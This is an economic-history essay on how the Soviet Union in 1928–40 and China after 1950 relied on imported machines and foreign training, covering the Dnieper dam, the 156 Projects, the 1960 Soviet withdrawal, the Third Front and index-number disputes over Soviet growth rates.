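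The Dnieper dam in Ukraine shows how a country could learn from imports within a single project. Construction began in 1927 under a Soviet chief engineer, I. Aleksandrov, with the American dam builder Hugh Cooper as chief consultant. Cooper spent only a month or two a year there, but he kept an American staff on site. The Newport News shipyard built the nine turbines, the largest in the world at the time. General Electric built five of the nine generators, and a Leningrad factory built the other four under American supervision. About 70 per cent of the hydroelectric equipment was American, and German and Swedish firms supplied much of the rest. The station opened in May 1932. Its planners assumed that enough factories would be built to use the power, which an American utility would have thought unwise.

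### What the imports cost

Rozengol’ts published the foreign currency spent on some of the largest plants, in round numbers.

| Plant | Million gold rubles |
|---|---|
| Gorky car plant | 40 |
| Stalingrad tractor plant | 35 |
| Dnieper power station | 30 |
| Moscow car plant | 25 |
| Moscow ball-bearing plant | 20 |
| Chelyabinsk tractor plant | 20 |
| Kharkov tractor plant | 20 |

The equipment for these seven plants cost 190 million, about a tenth of the almost 2 billion that he says the country spent on imported equipment under the plan. He gave no figure for Magnitogorsk. The three tractor plants in the table add up to 75 million, in line with the total he compared with the much larger bill for imported tractors. The customs table shows that the country spent 80 million on tractors and spare parts in 1931 alone, enough to pay for the equipment of all three plants.

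The bargain was worse than the 75 million suggests, because that figure leaves out imported metal and everything the country supplied itself, including bricks, housing, wages and two years of scrapped parts. Imports listed as pig iron rose from 34 million gold rubles in 1929 to 125 million in 1931. Many industries used the metal, but the new plants added to the demand. By 1933 imports of tractors and spare parts had fallen to 2.4 million, so the foreign currency saving was real and came quickly. But Rozengol’ts was arguing for self-sufficiency, and he counted only the cost that made it look cheapest.

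Machine tools give the best measure of how much the Soviet Union depended on foreign equipment. They cut and shape metal parts, including the parts of other machines. Rozengol’ts cites an April 1932 census that found 227,000 "lathes" in Soviet workshops, though the translator seems to have used the word for machine tools in general. Some 159,000 dated from after the revolution, and about 100,000 of those were imported, 70,000 of them during the first plan. He says Soviet makers supplied 38 per cent of the machine tools installed during the plan, up from 22 per cent before the First World War.

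Foreigners therefore supplied about 62 per cent of the new machine tools, when imports appeared to be only 4 per cent of investment in rubles. Counting machines avoids having to convert gold rubles into domestic ones, but it still understates the dependence on imports, because a simple Soviet lathe counts the same as an imported automatic machine that could do several times the work. Rozengol’ts meant the 38 per cent that was Soviet-made as proof of progress, but a worldwide AI buildout would have no outside supplier for the other 62 per cent.

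### Why foreigners were willing to sell

The Depression made it easy to buy machines, but the buying had already begun. Cooper's work on the dam started in 1927, and Ford signed in May 1929, five months before the Wall Street crash. Ford had its own reasons, since Model T sales were falling and Soviet tractor orders had dropped. According to a Soviet newspaper, Caterpillar, which made heavy crawler tractors, turned down a technical assistance contract even during the slump. Still, by 1932 many engineering firms were desperate for orders. Rozengol’ts claimed that the industry's output had fallen by 80 or even 90 per cent in some countries, and that Soviet orders filled 70 to 80 per cent of certain plants' capacity.

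By his figures, the Soviet share of nine leading countries' machinery exports nearly tripled between 1928–29 and 1932. Soviet equipment imports, by his figures and the customs table, were worth about 270 million gold rubles in both 1929 and 1932. If so, the share rose because other orders fell, and the nine countries' total machinery exports shrank by nearly two thirds. He may have understated the 1932 imports, as he seems to have done for 1933, so the Soviet Union could have bought somewhat more than in 1929. His figure of 80 per cent for the Soviet share of British machinery exports in 1932 is far too high for all machinery and may refer only to machine tools.

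Unemployment also made engineers and skilled workers easier to recruit. Scott left for the Soviet Union partly because he could find little use for his skills at home. In one announcement in August 1930, Amtorg listed 39 American consulting engineers it had hired, 27 of them for railways and other transport. One consultant could help several plants. Charles Butterworth, a forging specialist, spent eight months organizing production in Leningrad, then worked in Moscow, in Rostov, at the Dnieper site and at Nizhny Novgorod.

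The Depression made machines and engineers easier to get, but it also cut Soviet export earnings, and by 1932 the government could no longer pay for many of them.

### Germany's part

American engineers were the most visible, and American historians have written most about them, but by 1932 Germany may have been a more important supplier of machines than the United States. That year the Soviet Union bought most of the machine tools that Germany exported and, according to Rozengol’ts, 85 per cent of the cranes and 70 per cent of the excavators.

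German equipment filled much of Uralmash, a plant in Sverdlovsk that made machinery for mines and steel mills. Chelyabinsk bought German presses worth a million marks in one order, as well as gear-cutting, milling and grinding machines. At the Kharkov tractor plant, an American observer found only American and German equipment, and the German machines followed American patterns. Soviet buyers could therefore get American methods from Germany, often on easier credit.

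German workers also replaced American ones. At the end of 1930 a group of 20 American engineers led by William Martersteck came to Kramatorsk, a heavy machinery works in Ukraine, on a two-year contract paid mostly in dollars. After about a year the Soviet management cancelled the contract and offered to keep fewer than half of them at half pay. Most left. Some 500 Germans took jobs there for about 150 rubles a month and no foreign currency. Americans had been earning up to $1,000 a month plus several hundred rubles.

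### Copying and the end of the contracts

Soviet planners had expected from the start to copy plants. The Kharkov plant duplicated the one at Stalingrad, and its builders reused the dimensions of the Stalingrad steelwork, which a newspaper estimated would save 440,000 rubles on American steel. They had meant to build it without foreigners but soon brought in Leon Swajian, who had helped build Ford's River Rouge works at Dearborn. Swajian said no job he had worked on had gone faster. River Rouge had taken more than a dozen years, partly because Ford could add one department at a time and buy parts from other firms in the meantime. Kharkov had no such suppliers, so its builders had to put up every department at once.

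The Chelyabinsk plant made an almost exact replica of a Caterpillar tractor without a contract from the company. Soviet representatives in Detroit reportedly bought one of the tractors and took it apart. Sutton writes that the Soviet side began the plant without foreign help and called in Calder and others only after 35 of its engineers publicly complained, in March 1931, that the plant was close to collapse. But the headline over their letter refers to an experimental plant, and Carmody quotes an American journalist who saw Calder speak at the main plant's groundbreaking in July 1930, eight months before the letter. A year after the groundbreaking, Carmody found Calder there with almost nothing to do, because no steel had arrived for months.

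The plant opened in June 1933 and made 40 tractors that month. Its builders had planned for 50,000 a year, but Commercial Motor, a British trade paper, expected 2,000 in the first year and 6,000 in the second. Sutton, using German military records, estimates that the plant made about 6,460 copies of the Caterpillar tractor in 1937, the year it switched to a diesel version.

The currency crisis ended most of the big contracts in 1932, including Kahn's. The country still had drawings, some imported machines to copy, and a few thousand engineers who had worked with foreigners. One Moscow plant copied American Warner & Swasey lathes. Another, Krasny Proletarii, copied a standard German lathe and made 20 in 1932 and 550 in 1933, when its plan was 6,000. Copying saved research costs and licence fees, but the plants did not have the supplier's engineers to explain why a part had a certain shape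 or what steel it needed.

### How Western was Soviet technology?

Sutton argues that nearly all Soviet technology between 1930 and 1945 came from abroad. After a long search, he found only two important Soviet inventions, a method of making synthetic rubber and a boiler designed by the engineer L. K. Ramzin, along with a few lesser designs, including several aircraft and a machine gun. His evidence for the first plan is very strong because he traces plant after plant to named foreign firms, using American State Department files, trade papers and the Soviet press, which was fairly open about foreign help at the time.

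His conclusion about Soviet ability is the weaker part of his argument. We cannot tell from a design's origin who could run the plant, repair it or improve on it. Latecomers usually copy first, and Americans had borrowed from Europe for about a century before they overtook it. At Kramatorsk, Martersteck's group designed a blooming mill that the works later built itself, and in 1936 Kramatorsk made the first Soviet coking machine, from a Koppers model. Soviet engineers also dropped designs that did not suit their needs. The Leningrad tractor works changed from a Ford tractor, which was too light for Russian soil, to a heavier International Harvester model.

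The economist Harry Schwartz argued in 1950 that the Soviet Union could import fewer machines because its engineers had mastered foreign methods. Sutton replied that the new machine-tool factories had not reduced total demand for foreign equipment in the 1930s. If he meant purchases, his claim conflicts with customs figures, which show that equipment imports fell by about three quarters between 1931 and 1933. He may well be right if he meant what factories would have bought with more foreign currency, but trade statistics cannot settle that.

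Sutton's best evidence concerns the kinds of machine tool that Soviet factories made. Between 1932 and 1945, simple lathes and vertical drills made up about half of their output. In 1945 they made only 43 radial drills, 20 slotters and 5 planers, and Sutton concluded that the country depended on the West almost as much as it had in 1932. But 1945 is a poor year to judge by, because Soviet factories had spent four years making weapons while American wartime aid supplied the more complex tools. The factories had made 233 planers in 1932, so they made few in 1945 because they had other priorities, not because they had forgotten how.

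Sutton makes a large exception for weapons. Soviet tanks and some of the guns descended from Western models, but he judged that Soviet designers had done much more original work on them than on civilian goods, and that by 1941 the country had its own military technology. The Soviet Union had engineers who could innovate in the areas its leaders cared about most.

### What the country could make without help

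By 1934 the Soviet Union could make tractors, trucks, large electric generators, ordinary lathes and much of the equipment for a steelworks, mostly to foreign designs. The plan had put these products first. Rozengol’ts wrote that year that the country could manufacture any machine, but the quality of what it made was uneven, and factories were still running on machines bought abroad a few years before.

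The Soviet Union could not yet make the most precise and the largest machines. In 1936 the government went back to an American firm, United Engineering and Foundry of Pittsburgh, for mills that rolled wide, thin steel strip for car bodies. The contract covered designs, installation and help for Kramatorsk in building such mills. T. W. Jenkins, who supervised the preparations there, wrote in early 1937 that Soviet engineers could not yet work to American blueprints that required great precision, and that skilled workmen were scarce. P. Perepelitsa, a Soviet engineer who had just spent two years in United's American plants, largely agreed with Jenkins in his published comparison of the two workplaces. When the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement with Nazi Germany in 1939, it again asked for machine tools, including some of the largest available.

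## China with Soviet help and without it

In July 1960 China lost the Soviet Union as its main supplier of machines, designs and instructors. The change was so abrupt that some factories had received everything Soviet planners had promised and others nothing, so researchers can compare the loss of foreign machines with the loss of foreign knowledge.

### The 156 Projects

China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950. Between 1952 and 1957 they agreed on a set of industrial complexes known as the 156 Projects, and they eventually carried out 139 of them. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) puts the programme's value at $80 billion in 2020 prices, nearly 46 per cent of China's national output in 1949. An average project had eight or nine plants, which were copies of particular Soviet plants. The priorities resembled those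 of the first Soviet five-year plan. Only two projects were in light industry, while steel had a seventh of the projects and took 45 per cent of the money.

Little of the programme's funding came from abroad. According to Giorcelli and Li, the Soviet government gave no grants and lent China $300 million, a tenth of what Chinese leaders had asked for, to buy Soviet machinery at world market prices. The loan was less than 4 per cent of the programme's value. China had to pay for most of the rest out of its own output, so in 1955 it relied much more on foreign machines than on foreign finance.

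While it had Soviet help, China was also very open to foreign knowledge. Besides complete plants, the Soviet Union supplied drawings for hundreds of kinds of factory and designs for thousands of types of machine, according to *Sino-Soviet Cooperation*, an account of the alliance. Soviet specialists surveyed sites, directed construction and were supposed to stay about three years at a plant. They taught Chinese engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry, planning and factory organization, and showed supervisors how to check quality and schedule work. Some of what they taught was originally American, because Soviet planners had taken their methods of "scientific management" from the United States in the early 1930s.

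The Soviet foreign ministry counted 5,092 Soviet technical personnel working in China between 1952 and 1959, while *Sino-Soviet Cooperation* gives about 11,000 experts and advisers by 1959. The larger figure probably covers more kinds of adviser. Even 11,000 was a small number for a programme of this size.

The Soviet Union had also helped create the shortage it was now helping to relieve. During its occupation of Manchuria, in the north-east, Japan had built steelworks and mines. After the war the Soviet army took much of the machinery home, and by 1946 the region had lost at least half its steel capacity and over 80 per cent of its coal capacity. The Chinese government kept some Japanese engineers on to restart the plants and train staff. It barred them from the new Soviet machines, fearing they would spy, and had sent most of them home by 1953.

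Almost everything arrived late. Soviet factories had to make the equipment to order, often beyond their capacity, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of it. Some machines were so new that the specialists had to learn to run them before teaching anyone else, and then wait for translators to learn Chinese. Because China needed steel at once, the two governments temporarily installed older Chinese equipment in the new steel plants.

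### Backyard steel

China was still waiting for much of this equipment in 1958 when Mao launched the Great Leap Forward. Its leaders wanted to show that a country with little machinery could industrialize by using more labour. In late August the party leadership publicly committed to producing 10.7 million tonnes of steel that year, twice the 1957 output. The modern steelworks could not make that much, so local officials ordered villages, schools and offices to build furnaces. These were small brick and clay stacks that burned charcoal or poor coal. People fed them local ore and, where ore was short, scrap that included cooking pots and farm tools.

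The furnaces failed for chemical reasons. A simple furnace can melt iron out of ore, but the iron absorbs carbon from the fuel and becomes pig iron, which is hard and brittle. To make steel, a works has to burn off most of the carbon and remove sulphur and phosphorus, which make the metal crack. That takes higher temperatures, suitable furnace linings and a way of testing each batch. Villagers had none of these, and many had never seen iron made.

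The government announced that China had made about 11 million tonnes of steel in 1958, but later counted only about 8 million as usable. The 3 million tonnes it rejected were roughly what the small backyard furnaces had produced, so hardly any of their steel was fit for use. Usable output still rose by about half in a year, but the increase came from the modern works, many of which had Soviet equipment.

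The campaign took most of its labour from farming. By official claims, up to 90 million people were making iron and steel or supporting the work in the autumn of 1958, when the harvest was due. The official count of farm workers fell from 193 million in 1957 to 155 million in 1958. In many places crops rotted in the fields, and people cut down woodland for charcoal. Grain output fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960, and famine followed. Steelmaking was only one cause, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall to blame on lost labour, the new communes and bad weather. State grain purchases, based on exaggerated harvest reports, left many villages with too little to eat or sow.

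The small furnaces show what happened when China tried to expand industry without modern machines or trained people. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a whole economy closes to trade, because China was still importing Soviet plants. The better-equipped steelworks could resist some of the pressure of the Leap. Gardner Clark, an American economist who studied the Chinese steel industry for decades, found that managers trained by Soviet specialists coped with it more easily because they knew how to run blast furnaces with less coke and ore.

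### The withdrawal of July 1960

In July 1960, after several years of political quarrels, the Soviet government recalled its specialists and stopped delivering equipment. By the Chinese government's count, 1,390 specialists left within about a month. Giorcelli and Li write that the specialists took the relevant technical materials with them, but a good deal must have stayed at the finished plants, since workers there kept copying Soviet designs.

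Three steel plants show how much the timing of Soviet help mattered. The projects at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to include a copy of the same plant in Volgograd, and all three started work with old Chinese electric furnaces. The new blast furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan, and the Sino-Soviet split came before anyone replaced it. The Soviet instructors, whose translators had been slow to learn Chinese, arrived in 1958. They trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan.

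Clark visited all three in the early 1960s. He thought Baotou was an impressive modern works that produced high-quality steel. Tangshan had the same modern equipment, but its workers copied Soviet products without understanding them and scrapped an enormous amount of metal. Taiyuan looked new from outside but was full of machinery from the 1930s.

Giorcelli and Li used this accident as a test. They followed 304 steel plants in the 156 Projects, using the plants' yearly reports from 1949 to 2000. By 1960, 98 plants had received Soviet machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. None had received only training. They estimated this equation, shown here in simplified form.

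log(output of plant *i* in year *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *d*(*t*) + *b*(*k*) × machines(*i*) + *c*(*k*) × training(*i*) + error

Here *a*(*i*) accounts for lasting differences in size between plants, and *d*(*t*) accounts for whatever affected every plant in a given year. "Machines" equals 1 if the plant received Soviet equipment and 0 otherwise, and "training" is defined the same way. *k* is the number of years since the Soviet delivery or, for plants that got nothing, since its due date. Therefore *b*(*k*) measures how far plants with machines only had pulled ahead of plants with neither, and *c*(*k*) measures the additional gain from training.

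| Plants | Number | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet machines and training | 98 | Ahead of machines-only plants by 8% after 2 years, 19% after 20 and 49% after 40 |
| Soviet machines only | 91 | Ahead of plants with neither by 12% after 7 years, with no clear lead after 20 |
| Neither | 115 | Mostly flat |

Productivity, meaning output for given amounts of labour, equipment and materials, changed in much the same way. After 40 years, it was 46 per cent higher at trained plants than at machines-only plants.

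The comparison is fair only if luck decided what each plant received. Giorcelli and Li found that the three groups had similar output, workforces, locations and planned deliveries beforehand, and that their output had moved in parallel for five years. The government could not easily have sent the machines to the most promising plants, because Soviet factories had built them for particular sites and the translators had learned the vocabulary of a particular project. The government also did not give trained plants more materials or investment afterwards.

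Plants in a command economy had reasons to exaggerate their output, so the data need care. But the reports were for internal use, other steelmakers checked them, and the plants that received the steel could complain. Those customers rejected 6 to 19 per cent less steel from trained plants than from machines-only plants. The trained plants may have made better steel partly because Soviet specialists had shown them how to test molten iron in two minutes instead of 50, early enough to correct a bad batch.

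The advantage from Soviet machines faded partly because the machines became outdated. Soviet steelmaking equipment was among the best in the world in the 1950s, but by the late 1960s foreign steelmakers were adopting continuous casting, in which molten steel solidifies into long slabs instead of separate ingots. Chinese plants that had received Soviet training were much more likely to adopt it, and also more likely to adopt the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to burn off the carbon quickly. China was largely cut off from foreign suppliers at the time, and these plants often developed the equipment themselves.

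The steel plants could just about afford the new technology. According to records from the Anshan steelworks in the north-east, developing the oxygen process cost 26 million yuan and a continuous casting furnace cost 44 million. The 304 plants each kept between 8 and 18 million yuan of their profits a year on average, so the two together would have taken all of a plant's retained profits for four to nine years. The plants also ran their own technical schools, which mattered when the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that began in 1966, closed many universities. The government left these steelworks largely alone during those years, and they might not have done so well if they had lost their engineers.

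These results suggest that an economy can survive the loss of foreign machines if its people already understand the ones they have. But workers at the trained plants had learned from a more advanced economy, and they were adopting methods that engineers abroad had already proved. A worldwide AI buildout would have no outside economy to provide either the training or the proven methods.

Suppliers and customers of trained plants also produced about 20 per cent more than those of machines-only plants. Giorcelli and Li also discuss work by Stephan Heblich and colleagues, who compared counties that hosted the projects with similar counties that did not. The host counties were well ahead in the 1980s but had lost all of their advantage by 2010, because they had specialized too narrowly and innovated less. The two findings are compatible, since a trained steel plant can outproduce an untrained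 one while the town around it falls behind towns with more varied industry.

Giorcelli and Li also estimate that the programme's benefits were about 2.65 times its costs between 1952 and 1978. They compare 25 years of value added, about $392 billion in 2020 prices, with $148 billion for construction, the loan and the resources that farming lost. The ratio is probably too high. Value added includes the wages of workers who would have produced something elsewhere, and the calculation gives a dollar in 1978 the same weight as a dollar in 1952. It also leaves out the welfare losses from neglecting farming, which they say they could not estimate.

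### Oil and the bomb after the split

China's two most famous successes of the early 1960s, an oilfield and an atomic bomb, also began with Soviet help. Chinese drillers struck oil on the north-eastern plain in September 1959. The government named the field Daqing, or "great celebration", because the tenth anniversary of the People's Republic was days away. Tens of thousands of workers, many of them former soldiers, moved there in 1960 and lived in tents and mud huts. By 1963 Daqing was producing over 4 million tonnes of crude a year, about two thirds of China's output, and the government said the country could nearly meet its own oil needs.

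Soviet geologists had helped survey the Daqing region during the 1950s, and many of the Chinese engineers had studied with Soviet teachers. Much of the early drilling equipment came from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Chinese engineers then developed the field without Soviet supervision. They pumped water underground early on to keep up the pressure, a method already in use at large Soviet fields. Daqing relieved China's oil shortage, one of the most dangerous shortages a closed economy can have, but this was possible only because China happened to have a huge oil deposit.

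The Soviet government agreed in October 1957 to give China a sample atomic bomb and technical data, but in June 1959 it refused to deliver them. Meyskens points out in *The Third Front Campaign* that the broken promise was one reason Mao felt exposed in 1964. But the Soviet Union had already supplied a research reactor and much of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in the north-west. After the specialists left, Chinese engineers finished installing the equipment, and in January 1964 the plant produced uranium suitable for a weapon. China tested its first bomb that October and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

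The weapon designers also included several leading physicists who had studied in the United States, Britain, France or Germany before 1949 and had returned home. The government gave the designers priority over ordinary factories for equipment and skilled staff. Both projects show that China could complete difficult work alone when its leaders assigned enough of its best people to it, but few projects could have this priority at the same time.

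### The Third Front

The Third Front was an attempt to build a second industrial economy that could keep supplying the army if an enemy took the coast. Mao divided the country into a coastal First Front, a Second Front behind it and a Third Front inland. Planners wanted the inland bases to depend as little as possible on the rest of China, which itself depended little on the rest of the world.

Deng Xiaoping and other leaders at first preferred surveys and a few trial projects, because they feared another Great Leap. They gave way in August 1964, after American aircraft bombed North Vietnam. To avoid repeating the Leap, they let only the central planners start projects. Meyskens estimates that about 15 million people took part in all, 14 million of them from the countryside. The first wave, in the south-west, included railways, the steel town of Panzhihua and weapons plants around Chongqing.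 The Cultural Revolution interrupted it in late 1966, and fighting on the Soviet border in 1969 set off a second wave.

The programme raised its target provinces' share of national investment from 30 per cent or less to around 50 per cent, and the share fell back to 30 per cent or less afterwards, according to *China's security fears and the Cold War economy* (Batson, 2020). *Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2017) uses factory records to show that the region had 13 per cent of the large and medium-sized plants founded before 1964 and 32 per cent of those founded between 1964 and 1978. The region had about a fifth of China's people.

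Planners wanted factories near a railway but also dispersed and hidden, in caves if necessary. These requirements conflicted, because dispersing and hiding a plant made it harder to supply. In *The Third Front* (1988), Naughton mentions a bearing factory in Gansu whose local water was contaminated, so lorries had to bring in drinking water. Two inland steelworks still made far more iron than steel in 1985. Jiuquan made 620,000 tonnes of pig iron and only 5,900 tonnes of steel, while Shuicheng made 500,000 tonnes of iron and 35,000 of steel. Both sent out most of their iron for other plants to refine, although the programme was meant to make the interior self-sufficient.

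The hurry made this worse. Workers arrived before there was housing, and often before there were final plans. They built many projects so badly that repairs took years, longer than careful building would have taken. According to Naughton's *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years*, 2,100 people died building the railway between Chengdu and Kunming, and engineers have since abandoned about a quarter of the original line. Many plants produced nothing, and others made small batches largely by hand. In a 1984 report, the government judged only 48 per cent of the projects worth developing further.

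China may have wasted more in skilled people and knowledge than in construction. Changchun had the country's only real car and truck factory, which Soviet engineers had helped to build. When the government planned a second one in the mountains of Hubei, the best Changchun workers competed to go, and some of China's most advanced machines were sent too. The new plant was spread across several valleys and made very few trucks there. It did well only after it moved to the city of Wuhan. China had hoped to use people with Soviet training to start new plants, and it did, but it sent many of them to places where they could achieve little.

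In 1988 Naughton judged that the Third Front did more lasting economic damage than the Cultural Revolution. Meyskens is more sympathetic, pointing out that about a quarter of the money went to factories making war materials, that defence came before efficiency, and that the United States and the Soviet Union also spent enormous sums on threats that never materialized. Since no invasion came, nobody can show that the Third Front would have failed as a refuge. Even so, Naughton is more convincing about many individual plants, because half-finished machine works in remote valleys would have contributed little in a war even if they had survived a nuclear attack.

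Fan and Zou (2021), in *Industrialization from scratch*, also look for longer-term benefits by comparing places that were similar except for the features planners wanted, such as rugged land near a railway. The comparison relies on planners having chosen sites for military reasons rather than because the towns were already growing. As a check, Fan and Zou compare towns that already had a railway with towns that got one slightly too late to attract much investment.

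Places with more Third Front industry later had more private manufacturing. The 2017 draft found that where the Third Front's share of local employment was one percentage point higher in 1985, private manufacturing's share was 2.1 points higher in 2004, a difference equal to about 80 per cent of the average private share. Local private firms were also about 10 per cent more productive, and manufacturing wages were about 3 per cent higher. The new factory workers came mostly from nearby villages, so the programme had not simply moved people from other regions.

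Fan and Zou conclude that the Third Front reduced inequality between regions but likely made China's economy less efficient overall. The Third Front region was much less productive than the coast, and each factory attracted no more extra private industry in the poorest places than in better-off ones, so the same money would probably have produced more on the coast. Fan and Zou measured what happened after private firms could enter in the 1980s, and some of the local benefit might never have appeared if China had stayed closed.

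### Buying foreign plants again

The security fears that had driven the Third Front eased in 1971 and 1972, when China and the United States began to repair relations. The leadership started few new projects inland, but the Third Front still took about a third of the construction budget until the late 1970s because so many projects were unfinished. The United States also ended its trade ban, so China could buy from American firms as well as Japanese and European ones, which had already sold it a few plants in the mid-1960s.

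In early 1973 Chinese planners proposed to spend $4.3 billion on imported equipment, most of it over the next few years. The proposal included 13 large plants to make ammonia and urea, a concentrated nitrogen fertilizer, as well as factories for synthetic fibre. The American firm M. W. Kellogg won contracts for eight of the ammonia plants. West German and Japanese firms sold China modern rolling mills for the steelworks at Wuhan, where the original equipment was Soviet. The mills could roll wide, thin sheet that Chinese works could not yet make in quantity.

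Fertilizer came first because China had to feed many more people from about the same amount of farmland. Under self-reliance, counties had built hundreds of small plants, most of which made ammonium bicarbonate. This fertilizer is only about 17 per cent nitrogen, compared with 46 per cent for urea, and much of the nitrogen escapes as gas before crops can use it. Chinese engineers knew how to make ammonia but had no experience with plants that produced 1,000 tonnes a day. Building their own would have taken several years of trial and error while the population kept growing.

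Daqing helped make the change possible. China began exporting crude oil to Japan in 1973, and world oil prices rose sharply at the end of that year. The oilfield, once the showpiece of self-reliance, now earned foreign currency for imported plants. As in the 1950s, China bought knowledge along with the equipment. Foreign engineers lived near the building sites, and Chinese operators trained at the suppliers' plants.

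China imported far more after 1978, and the steel plants with Soviet training made better use of the opening to foreign trade. Giorcelli and Li find that, compared with plants that had received only Soviet machines, the trained plants bought 17 per cent less Western equipment to replace what they had and 20 per cent more to add to it. They also exported 34 per cent more steel to Western countries. The plants with only machines did no better in foreign trade than plants that had received neither machines nor training.

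Giorcelli and Li also trace today's largest Chinese steelmakers back to the Soviet programme, including Baowu, the biggest in the world, which they place in the Wuhan cluster. Baowu is a weak example because it was formed in 2016, when the Wuhan works merged with Baosteel, a larger Shanghai company that began building its first plant in 1978 with help from Nippon Steel of Japan.

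## How fast output grew

New steelworks and tractor plants are a poor measure of growth in a whole economy, because farming can shrink while industry expands. By official figures, Soviet national income rose fivefold between 1928 and 1940. Most Western economists who redid the calculation found that it roughly doubled, and the lowest estimate is a rise of about 50%. They disagreed mainly about how to combine tractors, steel and bread into one total when prices were changing as fast as output.

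### Why the estimates differ

Imagine an economy that makes only machines and cloth. In an early year it makes 1 machine, which costs 10, and 10 units of cloth, which cost 1 each. Some years later it makes 10 machines and 12 units of cloth. A unit of cloth still costs 1, but a machine now costs only 2 because factories have learned to make them cheaply.

At early prices, output was worth 1 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 20 at the start and 10 × 10 + 12 × 1 = 112 at the end, so it grew 5.6-fold. At late prices, the same quantities were worth 1 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 at the start and 10 × 2 + 12 × 1 = 32 at the end, so output grew 2.7-fold. If the change took twelve years, output doubled about every 5 years at early prices and every 8½ years at late ones.

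The gap arises because the goods whose output grows fastest usually fall most in price. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Both answers are valid, because early prices reflect how hard machines were to make at the start and late prices reflect how hard they were to make at the end. A common compromise, the Fisher index, is the square root of the product of the two answers, which is 3.9-fold here.

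Soviet growth in the 1930s is an extreme example of how much the choice of prices can affect measured growth. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison 2000) collects the rival estimates. Abram Bergson, the American economist whose work became the Western standard, found that national income rose 2.75-fold between 1928 and 1937 at 1928 prices, or about 12 per cent a year, but only 1.62-fold at 1937 prices, or about 5½ per cent a year.

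The effect was even larger for machinery. Richard Moorsteen, another American economist, estimated that output of civilian machinery grew 18-fold over those years at 1928 prices, 9-fold at 1937 prices and 5½-fold at 1955 prices. The price of tractors and motor vehicles fell by more than half, while their share of machinery output rose from 1 per cent to 37 per cent. Harrison's Fisher index for 1928 and 1937 prices gives about 13-fold growth, or a doubling roughly every two and a half years. But output started from a very low level, and many of the factories had just received foreign equipment.

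The official Soviet index also used early prices, but applied them badly. Statisticians valued all output at "unchanged prices of 1926/27", though many of the goods had not existed then. In 1934 officials in Moscow approved more than 39,000 of these prices, about 17,000 of them for machinery. For a new product they normally used the cost of the first batches, which was high because the factory was still learning to make it and inflation had raised all costs.

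Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a factory started making a pump in 1933 for 200 rubles and could soon make it for 100, while boots that had cost 10 rubles in 1926/27 now cost 30. The index still counted each pump as 200 rubles and each pair of boots as 10, so moving workers from boots to pumps looked like a huge gain. In 1937 heavy industry, defence and machine building made up 50 per cent of industrial output at plan prices but only 35 per cent at the prices factories charged.

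Managers had a reason to overstate output, because the state rewarded them for meeting targets in rubles and they could ask for high prices on new products. But most Western experts did not think Soviet statisticians had invented the totals. Harrison concludes that the official index for machinery alone did not exaggerate growth before 1937. It shows a 10-fold rise, less than Moorsteen's 13-fold, because machinery prices were falling at the time. The index for all industry was too high mainly because it gave fast-growing machinery far too much weight compared with consumer goods.

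The official figures for 1928 also left out small workshops, which made about a fifth of industrial output. When large factories replaced the workshops, the factories' output counted as growth. Correcting for this reduces the official rise in industrial output from 1928 to 1937 from 4.5-fold to 3.7-fold. Official national income excluded most services, which Soviet economists did not regard as productive.

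### Soviet growth from 1928 to 1940

The table shows total output and industrial output in 1940 as a percentage of 1928, with the yearly growth rate and doubling time each figure implies. Allen's figures, from *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, end in 1939. The last row uses estimates that the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin began publishing in the late 1980s, and his figure for total output is for 1941. The Maddison row comes from the economist Angus Maddison's historical tables, which many researchers use to compare countries.

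| Estimate | Total output | Growth per year | Doubling time | Industry | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 513 | 14.6% | 5 years | 646 | 16.8% | 4½ years |
| Moorsteen and Powell, 1937 prices | 203 | 6.1% | 12 years | 318 | 10.1% | 7 years |
| Bergson, 1937 prices | 197 | 5.8% | 12 years | – | – | – |
| Maddison | about 181 | 5.1% | 14 years | – | – | – |
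| Allen, 1937 prices | 172 | 5.0% | 14 years | – | – | – |
| Nutter | – | – | – | 312 | 9.9% | 7 years |
| Khanin | 150 | 3.2% | 22 years | 346 | 10.9% | 7 years |

The independent estimates of industrial growth are surprisingly close, at 10 or 11 per cent a year. Part of that growth was in weapons, and without them the American economist Warren Nutter's estimate falls from 9.9 per cent to 8.5. His 1940 figure also includes factories in territory the Soviet Union annexed in 1939 and 1940, which made about a tenth of Soviet industrial output. Leaving them out lowers the growth rate by roughly another percentage point.

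Total output is harder to measure than industrial output because it also includes harvests, livestock and services. The Western estimates in the table still fall between 5 and 6 per cent a year. Khanin's total is much lower, although his figure for industry is higher than the Western ones. Some historians have preferred the lowest available figure on the grounds that Soviet data always exaggerated. Harrison disagrees, because several of the low Western estimates for industry missed improvements in quality, such as a new tractor with twice the power of the old model. A reasonable summary at late prices is therefore 5 to 6 per cent a year for the whole economy and about 10 per cent for industry. Both rates would be considerably higher at early prices.

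### Growth and access to foreign machines

Chinese planners also set high prices for industrial goods compared with farm products, so official figures give too much weight to industry, the fastest-growing part of the economy. These figures imply growth of about 6 per cent a year from 1952 to 1978, while Maddison's tables give about 4.4.

The next table divides both drives into phases. The recalculated totals and industrial figures for the Soviet Union are Moorsteen and Powell's. For China, the recalculated totals are Maddison's and the industrial figures are official ones, which are probably too high. Growth in each Chinese phase is measured from the year before it began.

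| Phase | Total, official | Total, recalculated | Doubling time, recalculated | Industry | Access to foreign machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USSR 1928–32 | 16% | 2.4% | 29 years | 11% | Heavy imports, with a peak in 1931 |
| USSR 1932–37 | 16% | 9.4% | 8 years | 12% | Few new imports, but many recent ones in use |
| USSR 1937–40 | 10% | 5.7% | 13 years | 6% | Few imports |
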